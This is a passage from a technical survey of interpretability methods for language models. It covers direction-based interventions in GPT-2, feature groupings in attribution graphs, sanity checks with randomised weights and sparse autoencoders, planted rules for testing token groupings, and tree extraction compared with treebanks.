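Their example depends on using the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the length 1 the formula requires. Once scaled to length 1, it changes the output to 5, so the good direction passes the check. But the bad direction passes too, because its remaining part points the same way. A network with a single output is therefore too simple to show whether the check works. Wu and colleagues' more general point still holds, since real hidden states can vary in ways that later weights partly ignore, and a useful direction may include some of that variation.

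The two teams also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John then handed someone some milk, and must name Mary as the recipient. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that records which name came first. In the multi-layer perceptrons, the directions they found produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find anything.

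Makelov and colleagues found that intervening on one direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But the preference can fall that much without changing any answers. For example, if there are only two possible names and the right one's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same.

In a second task, about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction learned this way may only insert the other answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

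When Wu and colleagues ran the name task themselves, they got the intended answer about 70% of the time by changing the main hidden state after GPT-2's ninth layer. Changing any single attention head in that layer never produced the intended answer, and changing the two most important heads together produced it less than 20% of the time. An analyst who tests the members of a group only one at a time could therefore miss information that they carry together.

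Makelov and colleagues' concern seems justified when the question is what a model relies on, even if their check is imperfect. The second unit in the tiny network could control the output, but the network doesn't rely on it for any real input. Replacing whole vectors with real ones carries less of this risk than searching for a direction, because the replacements aren't chosen for their effect. Anyone who does search should test the direction on new inputs and check that the units carrying the effect also vary in ordinary runs.

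Careful studies of a model's internals can reach different conclusions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. gave contradictory but apparently valid explanations of the same model.

### Testing groups of internal features

Some of the most extensive recent tests of internal groups involve features instead of tokens. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate a model's multi-layer perceptrons using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. An attribution graph shows which active features influence one another and the answer. Researchers then group related features into supernodes, which correspond to the clusters in a token-grouping picture.

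In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) automated this step for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. For a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes several related prompts. The method records which words activate each feature most, uses fixed rules to give the feature a role and a name, and groups features that share both. For the Dallas prompt, it placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas" and "Say (Austin)".

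Intervention tests were only planned when the method first appeared, but the June 2026 version of the paper reports 44,596 of them. In each test, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one item, such as a state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model gave the second item's answer. One control used an equal number of random features from the same layers. The other used the most influential features in the graph, regardless of group. The table shows how often each method produced the intended answer.

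| Question | Pairs | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's maker | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

(The last two figures for influential features don't correspond to whole numbers of pairs, so that control may have covered fewer of them.)

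The named groups clearly do better than both controls, although they fail for most paintings. However, each pair's score is the best result from seven combinations of groups, including a search for a better strength when the default fails. The random control also had several attempts and a search. The default amplification is 20-fold, which may push the model far outside its normal range.

The automatic groups were about as effective as groups chosen by people. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point, the automatic groups worked 40 times and the human ones 38 times. Random features never worked. The automatic version for Dallas contains 458 features and the human annotation only 21, so most of the 458 may not be needed for this effect.

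These results support the groups' names more than the grouping. Amplifying features named "Say (Austin)" should make the model answer "Austin" even if each feature acts separately. Changing only the "Texas" group is more informative, because the model then has to compute the capital. To test the grouping, one could amplify each half of a group separately and check whether the two effects add up to the effect of amplifying the whole group.

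Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used gentler interventions on the same model. They had GPT-5 mini, another language model, sort the features into groups based on short descriptions. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, it found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". Setting this group to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised the probability, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly.

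This is good evidence that the features in those groups affect the answer. But the main comparison with random groups measures how easy the groups are to interpret, not how strongly they affect the model. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It chose correctly 80.8% of the time for automatic groups of roughly the same size as human ones, 66.6% for human groups and 22.1% for random groups. Patel and colleagues treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses and found their labels too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic problems.

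*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reports that in 2025 Basile and colleagues selected 32 attention heads related to toxic language. Suppressing these heads reduced toxic output by 34% to 51%, much more than suppressing random heads did. As with the features, it remains unclear whether the heads work together.

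## Checks with untrained models and planted rules

Nobody knows in advance which words an ordinary trained model combines, so researchers can't check a picture of its groups against a known answer. They can make that comparison if they run the same method on an untrained model, or on one they trained or built to follow a known rule.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and drew the maps again. Random weights erase everything the classifier has learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what it learned.

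Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps made from plain gradients and those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

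With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar if the signs of their scores were ignored. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop. The outline survives because the method multiplies a gradient by the pixel's value, so a black pixel with the value 0 scores 0 whatever the weights are.

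Adebayo and colleagues also trained new classifiers on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the labels. These classifiers did no better than chance on new images, yet their integrated-gradients maps still showed recognisable digits.

The weight test is easy to pass. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed it, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to another.

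### Patterns in models that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

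Its simplest example uses a BERT model with random weights. Some directions in the model's averaged token vectors correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual 5% threshold. About five in every hundred directions unrelated to sentiment would do so by chance, and none of the correlations remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing.

On 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing. But each layer's result was statistically indistinguishable from the results of the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random BERT still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a review roughly reflects which words occurred. The probe can then learn from its own training that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews.

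The comparison yields a *p*-value without any further theory. If *k* of *B* random models score at least as high as the trained one,

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

With 20 random models the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual threshold.

Training did make a difference in two other experiments. Probes for parts of speech did better on trained BERT than on the random models, but only in the middle layers. In the other experiment, which predicted the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers kept a small language model's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, which the random layers lowered to about 0.38. By the final layers, the trained model did clearly better than the randomised one, but much of the geographic information was already in the word vectors.

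Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the check on sparse autoencoders. These are similar to the transcoders in the previous section, but they learn to rebuild a model's hidden states. A language model writes a description of each feature. It then receives texts with some tokens marked and predicts, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

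In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models. Earlier work on one-layer transformers and on models trained on chess games found clear differences between trained and random networks, so the overlap isn't universal.

In one control, the trained model received a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so "good" never had the same vector twice. The scores for the feature descriptions fell almost to chance. Together with the good scores of the randomised models, this suggests that a feature is easy to describe largely because each word has a consistent vector. Features from the randomised models tended to respond to just one or a few tokens, while features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range. The description scores didn't reflect this difference.

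Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have learned anything from trained models. They don't conclude that the autoencoders learn nothing from them.

Researchers can also randomise the explanation method instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained only the rest.

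| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the hidden states | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of the descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row raises the most doubt about the methods in the previous section because it measures an intervention. If partly random features can steer a model as well as learned ones, successful steering doesn't show that the features are the model's own units. However, one of the three random versions isn't very random. It lets each feature's direction move up to 37 degrees from its random start (a cosine of 0.8), which leaves a good deal of room for learning.

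### Running the check on a dendrogram

Checking whether the picture changes with the model's weights is informative for a saliency map, but less so for a dendrogram, which will nearly always change because even small differences between vectors can alter the order of merges. For a dendrogram, it is more useful to check whether an untrained model gives an equally sensible tree.

Trained word vectors are enough to produce some sensible groups. Suppose "good" and "great" start with a cosine similarity of 0.7, and a layer multiplies every vector by a random matrix with 768 rows. The similarity will typically change by no more than about 0.02, so the two words still merge early. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but the example shows why random layers needn't destroy groups of related words.

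Word pieces can have the same effect even if the starting vectors are random. Suppose a tokenizer splits each of two rare adjectives into a different stem and "-est", and the analyst averages the pieces to get one vector per word. If the pieces' vectors are all perpendicular and equal in length, the two words have a cosine of 0.5, while words without a shared piece have a cosine of 0. An untrained model could therefore show a cluster of superlatives.

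Token position alone can make neighboring words look like phrases in a grouping picture, even when the model is untrained. In a model like GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and before training the attention weights are usually nearly equal. Each token therefore receives roughly the average of all the vectors up to its position. If the word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the averages at positions *s* and *t* (with *s* before *t*) have a cosine of √(*s*/*t*). In "The film was not good", the cosine is √(4/5) = 0.89 for "not" and "good" but √(1/5) = 0.45 for "The" and "good".

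Single linkage on these averages joins "not" and "good" first, then adds "was", "film" and "The". The formula uses only the words' order, so joining "not" and "good" first is not evidence that the model understands negation. The example leaves out the skip connection, which adds each word's own vector. If that vector has the same weight as the average, the merges start with "The film" and proceed in the opposite direction. In both cases, every cluster is a run of neighbouring words.

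Several kinds of randomisation are therefore worth trying, because they leave different things intact.

| What the analyst randomises | What could still produce sensible groups |
|---|---|
| All weights, including the word vectors | repeated words, shared word pieces and positions |
| All layers above the word vectors | the above, plus what the trained word vectors contain |
| The starting vector of every occurrence of a word | positions |
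| The labels, before fine-tuning the model again | everything the model learned before fine-tuning |

Suppose an analyst finds that 70% of the two-word phrases in a set of reviews merge immediately in the trained model's trees. In two of 20 models with random layers, the rate is also 70% or more. The *p*-value is 3/21, or 0.14, so the 70% rate is weak evidence that the layers have learned anything. To test Fu's claim about the root cause, the analyst would compare how often the class token merges last.

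No published study seems to have drawn trees for single sentences from both trained and untrained models. Fu used only trained models. The closest work, *From Topic to Transition Structure* (2026), clusters passages from novels and includes an untrained network of the same design as a baseline, to test whether the design alone creates apparent concepts.

*Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* (2024) groups whole inputs by the hidden state of their last token. It uses the starting word vectors as a baseline, which is simpler than a randomised one. Inputs from the same task formed tighter clusters as training went on, while the baseline changed little, so training produced this structure. The clusters kept improving long after the researchers would normally have stopped training, which raises some doubt about whether the model needed clusters that tight.

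Two studies cluster individual words across a large collection of news texts instead of within a sentence. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, sorted the last-layer vectors of about 210,000 word occurrences into 1,000 clusters with Ward linkage. Annotators looked at 279 clusters and found 243 (87%) meaningful. To find out how many of these depend on training, the annotators would also have to judge clusters from an untrained BERT, without knowing which model each cluster came from.

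Some of the clusters would probably pass that test. One contains decimals used as percentages, and its neighbour in the tree contains decimals used for sums of money. A number's own vector can't separate these uses, so BERT must have relied on the surrounding words. In other clusters, the words share a suffix such as "-est". Word pieces could account for part of that pattern, because Dalvi and colleagues averaged the pieces of split words.

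Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, compared clusters from seven models with existing categories such as parts of speech and suffixes. They counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster fitted one category. (Their formula divides by the size of the category instead of the cluster. This is probably a mistake, because a single cluster would then have to contain nearly every noun to match the noun category.) Between 44% and 72% of clusters matched a category. The highest figures came from two multilingual models, where many clusters consisted of words that shared a string of letters. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to how these models split words into many small pieces. That explanation doesn't require the models to have learned anything about language in training.

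A dendrogram that fails the check may still show something the model relies on. For example, a classifier that only adds up scores for its words relies heavily on the starting vectors, and groups based on those vectors would still appear with random layers. Failure shows only that the groups aren't evidence of what the layers learned. Passing doesn't prove that the model relies on the groups either, because training also shapes parts of the hidden states that don't affect the output.

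### Rules planted in the training data

Tests on untrained models reveal false positives. To check whether a method can detect real reliance, researchers need to know what the model relies on, which they can arrange by controlling what predicts the label.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tests saliency maps on images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a good map should highlight different parts of the same image for each network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, although it had failed the one by Adebayo and colleagues. The paper concludes that the result of a randomisation test depends on the images. If an image has only one object, a map that highlights the object looks the same whether the map reflects the network or just the image. The same problem arises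 with a short review in which only one pair of words could plausibly matter.

In 2022, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text by inserting special tokens that determined the label into some training examples. In the easiest version, one token always meant one label. In a harder version, a token determined the label only if a certain other token was also present, and in another, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

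The researchers first confirmed that the models had learned the rule. On test texts where only the inserted tokens predicted the label, these models were almost always right, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance. The researchers then recorded how highly each attribution method ranked the inserted tokens for both BERT and LSTM models.

No method was best throughout, and some popular ones did badly even with the easiest rule. Small choices made a large difference. With BERT, scoring a token by the length of its gradient vector worked well, but multiplying the gradient by the input and summing the results often did not. Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model. Their measure uses rankings of single tokens, so a method could rank both tokens of an ordered pair at the top without showing that the model uses them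 together.

### A planted rule for groups

A planted rule for testing a grouping picture should involve two words with dissimilar vectors, such as "Tuesday" and "copper". The researcher inserts them at random places in neutral texts and adds two decoys, "Friday" and "bronze", independently of the label. A picture based on similarity will tend to join "Tuesday" with "Friday" and "copper" with "bronze", while a picture of what the model relies on should join "Tuesday" with "copper".

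A model can follow the obvious rule, which makes the label positive only if both words are present, without combining the words. It can start at −1.5, add 1 for each word present and answer "positive" when the total is above 0. Each word's effect on the raw score then doesn't depend on whether the other is present.

A better rule makes the label positive if the text contains both words or neither, and negative if it contains exactly one. A model can't follow this rule by adding up a separate effect for each word. Suppose the score is *b* with neither word, and the words add *u* and *v*. Then *b* and *b* + *u* + *v* must both be positive, so their sum, 2*b* + *u* + *v*, must be positive. But *b* + *u* and *b* + *v* must both be negative, and they have the same sum, so it must also be negative, which is impossible. A model that follows the rule must therefore combine the words somewhere.

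This rule is also a good test of the methods in earlier sections. Deleting both words leaves the label positive, so a deletion score for the whole group would be close to 0. If the probability of "positive" is 0.99 with both words or neither and 0.01 with only one, the interaction is 0.99 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.96, near its maximum of 2.

The experiment would run as follows:

1. Train the model on equal numbers of texts with both words, neither, only "Tuesday" and only "copper". A model that uses just one of the words will be right half the time.
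2. Check that it is nearly always right on new texts of all four kinds, and that swapping the decoys for other words doesn't change its answers.
3. Draw the picture for many texts that contain all four words, and count how often "Tuesday" shares a group with "copper" and how often it shares one with "Friday".
4. Repeat with a model trained on the rule for "Friday" and "bronze". If the groups stay the same, they come from the words and not from the rule.

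Even if the picture groups "Tuesday" with "copper", the model may have given them similar vectors because both matter, not because the rule pairs them. A second rule for another pair, with its own output label, would separate these possibilities. All four words would then matter, and the picture would have to group each word with its partner.

A planted rule is more clear-cut than any pattern in real reviews, so a method that finds it may still miss subtler combinations. Failure to find it is more informative, because a method that can't show the only pair that matters is unlikely to show that "not" and "good" work together in a real review.

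### Models built from known algorithms

With a planted rule, the researcher knows what the model computes but not how. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The researcher then also knows what each layer computes and which positions it combines, and could compare every group in a picture with the program.

Tracr's weights are unlike those of trained models, however. It gives each variable in the program its own coordinates, which makes the hidden states unusually tidy, so a method that succeeds on them may fail on ordinary ones. As a compromise, InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) provides transformers that learn by ordinary gradient descent, but their training also rewards them for carrying out a known algorithm in chosen components and for keeping the other components from affecting the output. Researchers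 mainly use it to test circuit-finding methods, and adapting it to token groups would mean choosing algorithms that combine particular words.

Korznikov and colleagues built known answers into the data instead of a model. They made vectors of 100 numbers by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known features at a time, then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to recover the features. When all features were equally common, three of the four rebuilt the vectors fairly well, explaining about 67% of the variation, but found almost none of the features, and one of the three found only 3. The fourth kind, which allows only a fixed number of active features per vector, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version with common and rare features, it recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

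Good reconstruction was therefore no sign that an autoencoder had found the right features. The same caution applies to HyperABSA's silhouette scores.

### Trees compared with grammar

Treebanks, collections of sentences that linguists have parsed by hand, seem to offer another set of correct answers to check against. In 2020, Zhiyong Wu and colleagues extracted trees from BERT with a method called perturbed masking and scored them against treebanks. To measure the influence of "not" on "good", for example, they masked "good" and recorded BERT's hidden state at that position. Then they masked "not" as well and measured how much that hidden state changed. Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of influences, from which a standard algorithm builds a tree.

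The trees matched the treebanks better than baselines with no knowledge of language did, but for phrase structure they only slightly beat right-branching trees. A right-branching tree joins the last two words of a sentence and then adds the others one at a time from right to left. For "The film was not good", it contains the correct phrases "not good" and "was not good" and misses only "The film". English sentences often branch this way, so a tree built without a model can score quite well. The averages in the earlier example of an untrained model give exactly this tree.

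If a tree clearly beats such baselines, the hidden states contain information about grammar, but this doesn't show that a classifier's output depends on it. RoBERTa learns a great deal of grammar before sentiment fine-tuning, and some of that can remain in the vectors even if the classifier just counts positive and negative words. Perturbed masking is stronger evidence than similarity because it changes the input, but it measures the effect on a hidden state, not on the label.

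Dai and colleagues found in 2021 that trees drawn from a fine-tuned model can be more useful for sentiment than grammatical trees. They used perturbed masking to draw trees from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for aspect sentiment, the task that HyperABSA performs. Several other systems that normally rely on a parser did better with these trees than with the parser's. RoBERTa's trees departed from grammar in a way that suited the task, by connecting aspects more directly to sentiment words.

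As with the attention weights that Wiegreffe and Pinter gave to a simpler model, this is good evidence that the trees contain useful information. But the original RoBERTa might not use the connections that helped the other models. Dai and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa without any explicit tree matched or came close to the best earlier systems.

Scoring a picture against a treebank can penalise it for accurately showing how the model combines words. In "I don't think the film is good", grammar attaches the negation to "think", which is in a different clause from "good". A sentiment classifier that reads the sentence correctly has to combine the negation with "good", but a tree that joined them would score lower because it doesn't match the grammar.
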